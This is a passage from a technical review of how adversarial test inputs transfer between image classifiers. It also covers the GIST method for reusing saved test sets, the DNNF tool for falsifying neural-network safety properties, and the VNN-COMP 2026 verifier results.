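Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, while convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Every attack in the table transfers better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, but the best attack transfers almost as well to transformers.

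I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the source model but weaker on other models, because its small steps overfit the perturbation to the source. PGD also takes small steps, so the images saved from an ordinary PGD test, which are the ones a tester is most likely to have, are among the worst to reuse on a different model. MI-FGSM reduces this overfitting by adding earlier gradients to each new one. MEF searches for a region where all the nearby images also have a high loss, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

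I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 succeeded against ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time. An attack made on ViT itself, at the same budget, succeeded on every image. ViT would therefore score 92.5% when tested with the reused images and zero when attacked directly.

Even 7.5% may overstate the transfer, because Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target misclassifies, including any it would have got wrong anyway. Their adversarially trained target failed on 39.7% of the images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, which suggests that most of those failures were ordinary errors.

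Transfer rates also vary between studies of the same attack. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient, fooled MobileNet-v2 on 66.2% of images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports 95.3% with the same source model (ResNet-50), ten steps and a budget of 16/255, though its images were larger and the weights may have differed. For MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to a ViT, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports 49.5%, compared with 14.5% in the benchmark. A tester therefore can't use a published transfer rate to correct a replay score.

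Researchers disagree about how well attacks transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TGR, an attack designed for transformers, used ViT as the source and fooled convolutional networks on 58–80% of images and other transformers on 61–75%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports a clear gap for a simpler attack, which used ViT-B/16 as the source and fooled four undefended convolutional networks on 17–36% of images and five transformers on 28–61%. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference, because only the benchmark includes VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, the networks TGR fooled most often.

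Changing the source model can even reverse which target model fails more often. When MI-FGSM generates the test inputs from ResNet-50, the convolutional network Inception-v3 fails more often than the transformer PiT (37.4% compared with 22.5%). When a different attack, ATT, generates them from ViT, PiT fails more often (68.3% compared with 63.0%).

### Making a set that is worth saving

For a test set that will be reused on other models, the choice of source models matters as much as the attack. A larger source model is not necessarily better. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that, for at least seven target models, their attack transferred better from ResNet-18 than from the much deeper ResNet-101.

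Test inputs transfer better when they are made by attacking several models together, as they did for models C and F. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, attacking four convolutional networks together raised success on two transformers, from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) attacked several transformers together and averaged 88.3% success on convolutional networks, still well below its success on other transformers.

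Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal and the norm. Targeted attacks usually transfer poorly because the target model has to make one particular mistake. One targeted attack in the benchmark reached its chosen class on 100% of images for ResNet-50, 6.2% for VGG-16 and 0.9% for ViT. Attacks that change only a small fraction of the pixels also transfer poorly to transformers. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a version of PGD that changed 10% of the pixels fooled ResNet-50 every time and five transformers 6.9% of the time on average. The best earlier sparse attack reached 9.1%, and the paper's method reached 13.5%.

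### How GIST chooses among saved sets

A laboratory that has tested many models may have dozens of saved test sets. *GIST* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) proposes a way to pick the most useful ones for a new model. The goal is to find as many different kinds of failure as a newly generated set would, not to measure robust accuracy.

The preparation takes place once, before the new model arrives:

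1. Collect reference models trained for the same task, each with a test set that the same technique generated for it.
2. Choose a property that the reused sets should preserve.
3. Choose a way to measure how similar two models are.
4. Treat one reference model as if it were new. For each of the other models, record its similarity to this one and how much of the property its test set preserves.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two, then repeat with a different model left out. Keep the similarity measure if the correlation is high enough for enough of the models.

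GIST measures a new model's similarity to each reference model, then runs the test sets of the most similar ones on the new model.

The leave-one-out step is necessary because nobody knows what a fresh test set for the new model would contain. A reference model already has its own test set, so GIST can check its choices against that set.

Tambon and colleagues tried two properties. For fault types, they grouped a model's misclassified inputs into clusters of similar failures and calculated

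coverage = fault types found by both the saved set and the fresh set / fault types found by the fresh set

If a fresh set would reveal ten fault types and a saved set reveals four of them, coverage is 40%. To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers retrained a DenseNet on 85% of one cluster. Its accuracy on the rest of that cluster was 74–100%, depending on the cluster, but stayed at about 10% or lower on the others. The other property, neuron coverage, divides each monitored unit's output range into sections and counts how many of the sections reached by the fresh set are also reached by the saved set's failing inputs.

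Of the six similarity measures compared, PWCCA and J-divergence worked best overall. PWCCA compares the models' internal features by finding the directions in which they are most strongly correlated. J-divergence compares the probabilities that the models assign to each class.

### What GIST recovered, and where it failed

The CIFAR-10 experiments used five convolutional architectures with ten seeds each. For every model, Tambon and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs by fuzzing, which makes small changes to existing images, and another 1,000 with a generative network. For Movie Review, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, they used five language-model architectures and generated about 400 inputs per model by changing words in the text. The reference model and the model under test always had different architectures, so every result is for transfer between architectures.

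The table shows how many of the fresh set's fault types the saved sets found, as a range across the five architectures:

| Inputs | One set chosen by GIST | Four sets chosen by GIST | Four random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fuzzing | 30–46% | 71–83% | 69–79% |
| CIFAR-10, generative network | 23–35% | 58–76% | 57–74% |
| Movie Review | 33–40% | 74–77% | 68–70% |

Most of the improvement comes from using four sets instead of one. Choosing them by similarity adds up to about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 9 on Movie Review. The Movie Review figures come from taking the closest model of each architecture. Taking the four closest models regardless of architecture found only 61–68% of the fault types, fewer than random choice, because models of one architecture tended to share their faults.

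Selecting by similarity failed most clearly with the fuzzed images on PreResNet20, the smallest residual network in the study. For fault types, the median rank correlation between PWCCA and coverage was −0.22, so more similar models tended to have less useful test sets. In the median case, 62% of the available sets were better than the one selected using PWCCA. J-divergence had a positive correlation, 0.25, but 53% of the sets were better than the one selected using it. These two results contradict the claim by Tambon and colleagues that selecting by similarity is always better than selecting at random.

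For neuron coverage, PWCCA worked (a correlation of 0.36), but J-divergence failed on the same model and images, where 91% of the sets were better than the one it chose. So a laboratory has to validate the measure separately for each property. A good average across architectures can also hide an architecture where the measure fails.

How much a saved set of test inputs preserves also depends on whether fault types or neuron coverage is measured. With fuzzed images, four sets recovered more than 80% of the fault types on the two VGG networks, but only 33–39% of the neuron coverage.

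### The time GIST saves

Fuzzing took roughly 2,000 to 8,000 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, and generating the altered reviews took 12,000 to 14,000 seconds per language model. For the fuzzed images, GIST's preparation took about 9,800 seconds for fault types, mostly for clustering, and about 3,100 seconds for neuron coverage. Once preparation is done, GIST chooses test sets for a new model in 30 seconds or less, plus the time to run the inputs.

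Tambon and colleagues divide coverage by the share of the usual time that GIST takes. Recovering 70% of the fault types in half the time gives 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and anything above 1 counts as a gain. GIST generally scores above 1 after two to four new models, and sometimes after one if the property is neuron coverage. This measure may be unsuitable for safety tests because saved time can compensate for missed faults. The calculation also assumes that the reference models and their test sets already exist.

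Reusing test inputs saves the most time on big models. Fuzzing PreResNet1202, a very deep network, took 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Four saved sets of test inputs recovered more than 70% of both properties.

None of these percentages can be used as a measure of robust accuracy. A saved set covers a fault type if at least one input reveals it, so a model could fail on only 20 of 1,000 replayed inputs, for 98% accuracy, and those 20 failures could still reveal every fault type that a fresh set would have found.

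### Interpreting a failure and a pass

If the new model misclassifies a replayed input, and the input is within the budget and still belongs to its original class, the failure is real no matter which model the attack used. The tester should measure the change again after any resizing and also run the unaltered image, since the model may misclassify that too. Low accuracy on a complete replayed set, with one altered version of every test image, is therefore enough to reject the model without running an attack.

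A pass shows only that the new model handles those particular inputs. Even a large saved set is weak evidence of robustness, because thousands of images made for one model may all change the input in directions that do not affect the new one. To claim robustness, the tester has to rerun the attack on the new model. The saved images are still worth adding to that test.

Replay scores are especially misleading for comparing a new model with the model that supplied the inputs. If the saved set contains only successful attacks on the old model, the old model scores zero, and almost any replacement will score higher, including a retrained copy that is no more robust. Such a set also cannot reveal regressions, because the old model already misclassified every input in it. A developer can test for regressions by keeping altered inputs that the current version classifies correctly, such as failures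 that an earlier update fixed, and checking that the next version still classifies them correctly.

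## Using attack libraries to check general safety properties

Most attacks are designed to change a classifier's answer, but many safety rules do not involve classes. DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle and a probability that the drone is about to hit something. An engineer might require that the steering angle stay within 5 degrees of zero whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1. CleverHans has no attack for finding violations of such a rule, because there is no class label to change.

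In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) use existing attacks to check general safety properties by changing the network instead of the attack. Their tool, DNNF, adds layers that turn the network into a classifier with two classes, "no violation" and "violation". If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "no violation" to "violation", it has found an input that violates the property. Such an input is called a counterexample, and a tool that searches for one is called a falsifier.

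### The reduction step by step

DNNF prepares the attack as follows:

1. Negate the rule. For the drone, a violation is an image with a collision probability of at most 0.1 and a steering angle outside the range from −5 to 5 degrees.
2. Split the negated rule into cases whose conditions must all hold together. The drone rule has two cases, steering below −5 and steering above 5.
3. Rewrite each condition as a weighted sum that is at most some constant. If the condition is strict, such as "below −5", lower the constant to the next number the computer can represent.
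4. Add a layer in front of the network that computes xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)zᵢ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest allowed values of input i. The attack then chooses each zᵢ between 0 and 1.
5. Copy the inputs to the end of the network, so that a condition can involve both inputs and outputs.
6. Add two layers after the network. One measures how far each condition is from holding, and the other adds up these shortfalls.
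7. Attack the combined network, with "no violation" as the correct class. Repeat for every case.

The front layer leaves DroNet's inputs unchanged because its pixels already run from 0 to 1. It matters more for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One ACAS Xu rule lets the first input vary from 0.60 to 0.68 and the second from −0.5 to 0.5. A step of 0.05 in z moves the first input by 0.004 and the second by 0.05, so the same step size covers 5% of each range.

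### One case of the drone rule

Take the case where steering is below −5 degrees. With P for the collision probability and S for the steering angle, and ignoring the tiny adjustment in step 3, the added layers compute

v = max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, S + 5)

The combined network outputs the pair (v, 0). If v is positive, "no violation" has the higher score. If v is zero, both conditions hold and the image is a counterexample.

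| Collision probability | Steering | Collision shortfall | Steering shortfall | v | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2° | 0.20 | 3 | 3.20 | no |
| 0.05 | −4° | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| 0.40 | −8° | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | no, because the rule does not apply |
| 0.08 | −6° | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

An attack that starts at the image in the top row has to lower the collision probability and push the steering further negative. Once the probability drops below 0.1, its term is zero and the attack works only on the steering.

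The two outputs are equal at a violation, so the tool has to treat a tie as a success. NumPy's `argmax` breaks ties in favor of the first value, which here means "no violation", so a program that only checked for a changed label could discard a real counterexample. Shriver and colleagues avoided this by having the fuzzer they tested report a violation whenever the first output was no larger than the second.

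### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network satisfies the rule if and only if every combined network outputs "no violation" for all z between 0 and 1. This holds because any violation falls under at least one case, the front layer can produce every allowed input, and v is zero exactly when all the conditions of the case hold.

The theorem requires the rule to be a combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", so the allowed inputs and outputs must form a union of convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. L∞ and L1 limits on a perturbation qualify, but an L2 limit does not, because its boundary is curved. Step 3 also assumes that every constant has a largest number below it, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of real numbers.

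With these conditions, the method could express every rule in 16 of 17 existing benchmarks. In the remaining one, it could not express a rule about how a cruise-control system behaves over time. The software is more limited because it accepts only a separate range for each input, which rules out L1 limits. It fully supported 13 of the 17 benchmarks.

A rule can also cover two networks at once. DNNF joins them into one network and searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than the rule allows. A developer could use this to compare a quantised model with the original.

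The theorem guarantees that if an attack finds a counterexample, the original network breaks the rule, apart from rounding errors in the added layers. A counterexample may still exist even if the attack finds none.

### Falsifiers compared with verifiers

Shriver and colleagues tested five CleverHans attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and L-BFGS, an early attack based on general-purpose optimisation. They also ran a fuzzer, TensorFuzz. PGD restarted from new random points until it succeeded or an hour had passed, and the other attacks ran once.

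All the attacks used CleverHans's default settings, with two small exceptions in the code released with *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. L-BFGS needed a target, and DeepFool had to consider two candidate classes because the combined network has only two.

The comparison included four general verifiers, Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. These are the numbers of violations that each group found on three of the benchmarks:

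| Benchmark | Problems | Falsifiers | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, two networks that steer a car | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Two MNIST networks | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On DAVE, the 82 violations include all 33 that the verifiers found. Those 33 all came from Neurify, so the comparison is between six falsifiers and one verifier. Reluplex could not run on these networks, Planet ran out of time, and the version of ERAN in the study is designed to prove rules, not to find counterexamples. Neurify found its violations on the smaller DAVE network (10,277 neurons) and ran out of memory on the larger one (82,669 neurons). The falsifiers' median time per violation was nearly the same on both networks, at 20.2 seconds on the smaller and 20.7 on the larger.

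DroNet has more than 475,000 neurons and contains shortcut connections that none of the verifiers could handle. PGD and the basic iterative method each found counterexamples to all ten rules. These rules apply to every combination of 40,000 pixel values, so a counterexample may look like static. It proves the rule false as written, but an engineer would still want to know whether the drone's camera could record such an image.

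Verifiers did best on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs. Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers there, although the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz was the most successful falsifier on ACAS Xu but found no violations on DAVE. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its random changes cannot cover DAVE's 30,000 inputs well enough.

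Verifiers soon got better at ACAS Xu problems. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the verifier nnenum settled 185 of 186, proving the property in 138 and finding violations in 47. DNNF found 41 violations but, like any falsifier, could not prove that a property holds. For networks this small, an engineer should use a verifier from the start.

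DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger one, although the rules and the reduction were the same for both. Other attacks found violations on the larger network, so DeepFool missed counterexamples there. Shriver and colleagues suggest that its default settings may be the cause.

### Whether the added layers can hide gradients

DNNF adds layers between the network and the attack's loss function, and carelessly designed layers there can mask gradients. Shriver and colleagues did not test whether DNNF's layers do this. They left a systematic study of what affects the falsifiers to future work, though the formula for v gives part of the answer.

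The added layers do not themselves block the gradient. Each term of v is the larger of zero and a linear function, so v is convex in the values that enter the added layers. A convex function can be flat only at its minimum, and the minimum of v is zero as long as some combination of values satisfies the case. Wherever v is positive, some change in those values would therefore lower it. The attack still relies on the network's own gradient to find which pixels would produce that change.

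The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can still vanish, as it did for the model with logits multiplied by 100. The loss has slope p − 1 with respect to v, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) is the probability of "no violation". At v = 3.2 the slope is about −0.04, which is enough for an attack, but at v = 20 it rounds to zero.

The combined network loses its gradient once v exceeds about 17, much sooner than an ordinary classifier would. In an ordinary classifier, the attack can still use the runner-up's logit, but in the combined network that logit is the constant 0, which no pixel affects.

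A rule written in degrees can reach such values. If the drone currently steers at +15 degrees and the case requires less than −5, the shortfall is 20. In radians it is only 0.35, and the gradient remains usable. AutoAttack's DLR loss doesn't help because it needs at least three classes and the combined network has only two. It is simpler to have the attack minimise v directly, since the slope of v with respect to itself is always 1.

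Units also determine which condition the attack works on. Suppose that, for the image in the top row of the drone table, brightening one pixel lowers the collision probability by 0.01 but turns the steering 0.1 degrees the wrong way. With steering in degrees, v rises by 0.09, so PGD darkens the pixel. With steering in radians, v falls by about 0.008, so PGD brightens it. Both versions of the rule have the same counterexamples, and the theorem applies to both, but the attack follows a different path for each.

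The network's last layer can weaken the gradient too. DroNet produces its collision probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The example in DNNF's *Basic Usage* avoids the flat part by setting the limit on the score before the sigmoid, at −2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. The example also gives steering in radians. PGD finds a violation in 0.69 seconds.

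One of the 2021 competition's benchmarks roughly tests DNNF on an ordinary robustness problem, where an attack doesn't need the added layers. The task was to make three CIFAR-10 networks choose a particular wrong class within an L∞ budget of 0.012 or 0.024. DNNF, using its own version of PGD, found two violations. Four verifiers found 52 or 53 each, and at least three of them include some kind of gradient search or attack. One of these, VeriNet, ran without a graphics card, as DNNF did, so slow hardware probably doesn't explain the gap.

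The added layers, the attack settings, or a fault in the connection to the network may have contributed. To separate these causes, a tester could run the same PGD code on the same images with and without the added layers. The competition's overall totals, 55 violations for DNNF and 177 for each of the two best verifiers, are less informative because DNNF has results for only some of the benchmarks.

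Several later tools avoid the two-class construction. Bak and colleagues describe the verifier OVAL, whose developers adapted the MI-FGSM attack to search directly for violations of general rules. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) uses a sampling method that needs no gradients. The method found most of the ACAS Xu violations much faster than nnenum and Neurify, but tests on image networks were left for future work. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) extends PGD-based adversarial training from small regions around an example to more general rules.

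### Moving a rule to another network

DNNF keeps the rule in a separate file from the network, so a tester can check the same rule on a retrained model or a new architecture without writing a new attack. DNNV, a companion tool by the same researchers, applies the reduction to verifiers. According to *DNNV* (2021), the reduction and steps that simplify the network together raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. DNNV also reruns every counterexample through the network to confirm that it breaks the rule.

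Some rule files still depend on the architecture. The DroNet example locates the pre-sigmoid score by its position in the network's sequence of operations. In a network with different final layers, that position could hold a different value, so the tool might check the wrong quantity. The tester also has to confirm that the new network lists its outputs in the same order and uses the same units.

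A more complex network may not run without new code. Von Stein and Elbaum (2022), in *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*, tried DNNF on the main network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. That network has four inputs and 6,472 output values, while the networks DNNF had handled before had one input and at most ten output values. Getting DNNF to work on it took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, mostly tests. They had to add a missing operation and a way to hold three of the inputs fixed while the attack changed the camera images.

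They then checked three rules on ten road images, allowing changes of up to ε = 10. PGD had 100 restarts of 100 steps in each run, and they ran it ten times per image:

| What must stay nearly the same | Runs that found a violation, out of 100 | Images with at least one violation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lane lines | 17 | 4 |
| Position of the nearest lane lines | 47 | 6 |
| Confidence in the position of cars ahead | 58 | 6 |

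In one counterexample, the predicted right-hand lane line moved by 1.118 metres, more than the 0.925 metres the rule allowed. Random noise of the same size barely changed the predictions on the images von Stein and Elbaum tried. They did not test whether the counterexamples would make a car leave its lane.

The table also shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no violation exists. For the lane-confidence rule, all 17 successes came from four images. PGD missed a violation in 23 of the 40 runs on those images, even though each run could take up to 10,000 steps. For the rule about cars ahead, PGD with the same settings failed in only two of the 60 runs on images where a violation existed. So an attack can be reliable for one rule and unreliable for another, even on the same network.

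DNNF can also help test a system that is not a neural network. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) record simulated runs of a physical system and train a network to imitate it. They search the network for a counterexample to the safety property, then run it on the original simulation. If the simulation does not violate the property, they exclude that counterexample and search again. They chose the network's architecture by trial and error, adding layers and neurons until the search succeeded often enough.

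## Combining attacks with formal verification

Testers can learn more by running an attack and a verifier together than by running either alone. For each test input, the attack first searches the allowed region for a counterexample. If it finds none, the verifier tries to prove that none exists. Some inputs may stay undecided because the verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too loose.

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 inputs this way:

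| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 520 |
| Counterexample found | 310 |
| Undecided | 170 |

True robust accuracy on these inputs is at least 52%, because 520 have a proof, and at most 69%, because 310 are known to fail. The attack alone would have given 69% and the verifier alone 52%. More computation can only narrow this range, since each new proof raises the lower end and each new counterexample lowers the upper end. The range assumes that the proofs and counterexamples are correct, which is not a safe assumption.

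The undecided inputs can be numerous enough to hide which of two models is better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks were for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255:

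| Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved safe | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The narrower network leads by almost six points on proofs, but the wider one may still be more robust. The upper ends assume that the model failed on every image with neither a proof nor a timeout. Across all six networks, 2,994 images timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

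### Bounds and branches on a small network

A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows how a verifier works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂

The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of s = 0.25, and the model's answer is right as long as s is positive. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every value, layer by layer. The input to each hidden unit lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the score stays positive. The bound is too pessimistic because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 0.2 at once, since h₁ does so only if the second pixel is at 0.6 and h₂ only if that pixel is at 0.4.

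Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. If the input z to a ReLU unit runs from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the output is never above the straight line between its two end values:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here the line is 0.1 + z/2. Adding the lines for both units cancels the second pixel and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.3, which is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least −0.05, which is closer but still not a proof.

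Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. In one case a unit is "on" (z ≥ 0) and outputs exactly z, and in the other it is "off" and outputs zero. Neither case needs a linear approximation for that unit.

| Case | Highest h₁ + h₂ | Lowest score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.3 | −0.05 | split unit 1 |
| Unit 1 off | 0.2 | 0.05 | proved |
| Unit 1 on | 0.3 | −0.05 | split unit 2 |
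| Units 1 and 2 on | 0.2 | 0.05 | proved |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0.2 | 0.05 | proved |

The three final cases cover every allowed image, so the model is robust here. Intervals alone could prove robustness only for budgets below 0.0625, and the linear bounds only below about 0.083. Branch-and-bound can prove it up to the true limit of 0.125.

At a budget of 0.15 the network has counterexamples, such as (0.65, 0.5), where the score is −0.05. PGD with suitable steps finds one from three-quarters of random starts. In the remaining quarter of the region, both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. A verifier avoids this problem because it examines the cases whether or not a gradient leads to them.

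### Why size and layer type matter

Splitting n ReLU units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. Verifiers can still work in practice because they need to split only units whose input could be either positive or negative, and they split the most promising ones first. A larger perturbation budget leaves more units to split. Each approximation also loosens the bounds in later layers, so deeper networks are harder to verify.

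A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so two cases describe it exactly. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so a verifier still has to approximate them after splitting. Attention layers in transformers are harder still because they multiply together values that vary with the input and apply a softmax. Each operation also needs its own bounding rule in the verifier's code, and many tools lack rules for some operations. Bright, an entrant in the 2026 competition, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

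### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The regular track had 24 of the benchmarks, with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had the other six. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Each benchmark counts equally towards the total.

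α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points on the regular track. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems undecided. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,813.6 and 1,725.5.

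These are α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, 13,000 weights | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | fully connected, 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional, 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | fully connected, 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
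| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional with on/off values, 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT | small vision transformers, 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification tools left far more problems undecided on a transformer (ViT) with 76,000 weights than on a convolutional network (VGG-16) with 138 million. This is partly because transformer layers are harder to verify, even though the benchmark's designers had limited the transformers to two or three layers and replaced one type of normalisation with an easier one. But the undecided shares don't rank architectures fairly, because the benchmarks also differ in their problems and time limits. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a few pixels change, while the ViT designers removed every image that a basic verifier could easily prove safe. The CORA benchmark gives tools only about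 30 seconds per problem.

The traffic-sign networks use a sign function, which, like rounding, has no useful gradient. No tool proved that any property held for them, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one.

On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image for which PGD found one in 1,000 restarts, so a false proof would be hard to expose. The verifier Marabou also reported 100% on this benchmark in 2023, and the organisers later found that result unsound. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks in 2026 and settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems. Its ViT result may be right, but it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

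Some of the other answers scored as proofs are not proofs either. SobolBox samples the network, looks for extreme outputs and answers "no violation" if the range it has found contains none. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but the competition counted 204 of these answers as correct. Under the competition's points and penalties, guessing raises a tool's expected score if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

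The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and 955 for Agate. Most of these are probably not false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The penalty is large enough to decide a benchmark. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems correctly, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero.

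### Which tools attack first

Several entrants search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. SuperSimple runs PGD and then two kinds of linear bound propagation, with no branching. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs first. n2v includes a PGD search, though its developers do not say when it runs. Agate, by DNNF's developer David Shriver, runs an attack and branch-and-bound in parallel.

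The descriptions of the top three tools do not mention a separate attack, but the running times of two of them are consistent with a quick search for counterexamples at the start. On the first few dozen ACAS Xu problems, α,β-CROWN typically needed 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for a proof and under half a second for a counterexample. Vibecheck was also usually faster when a counterexample existed, while PyRAT's times show no such gap.

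SuperSimple, which uses only the simple steps, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Each tool found 662 of its counterexamples on safeNLP. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. A short attack is therefore well worth running first, but on harder problems it misses about a third of the counterexamples a full verifier can find.

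### What ONNX and VNN-LIB make portable

All the tools read ONNX and VNN-LIB files. An ONNX file holds the trained network's operations and weights, and a VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. For the small network above, the VNN-LIB file would declare two inputs and one output, limit both inputs to between 0.4 and 0.6, and limit the output to at most zero. If some input meets all these conditions, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

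The original VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the syntax, number types and meaning of a query. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version in the new format, and four in the extended track used only that format.

Like DNNF's rule files, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query is separate from the network. It declares what the inputs and outputs look like but does not name a particular ONNX file, so a tester can reuse it on any model with matching inputs and outputs. Queries about a value inside the network are less portable because they identify that value by its name in the ONNX file.

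The format matches inputs and outputs by their order and checks their types and shapes, so it would not detect that a new model lists its classes in a different order. The files also don't record image preprocessing unless it is part of the ONNX model.

One query can now involve several networks. The `equal-to` keyword declares a second copy of the same model, which is useful for rules that compare two inputs. The `isomorphic-to` keyword declares a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a quantised version. Verifiers can then share bounds between the two networks. In a new benchmark that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems, with 46 proofs and four counterexamples. Only three other tools settled any.

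### Checking a counterexample

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. The claim is checked by running the network on that input, but rounding can affect the result. Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance on every condition in the query. The tolerance enlarged the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another got credit for a counterexample just outside the original region.

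The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

1. The input must meet the specification exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers ignore any outputs the tool submitted. They recompute them with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0 under Python 3.12, on the processor of the machine type the team chose.
3. If the recomputed outputs also meet the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct.
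4. If the outputs miss by no more than 0.0001, the organisers class the counterexample as "correct with tolerance".

For a rule that is violated when the score is zero or less, the possible outcomes are:

| Input inside the region? | Recomputed score | Points | Refutes another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | −0.05 | 10 | yes |
| yes | 0.00003 | 10 | no |
| yes | 0.02 | −150 | no |
| no | −0.05 | −150 | no |

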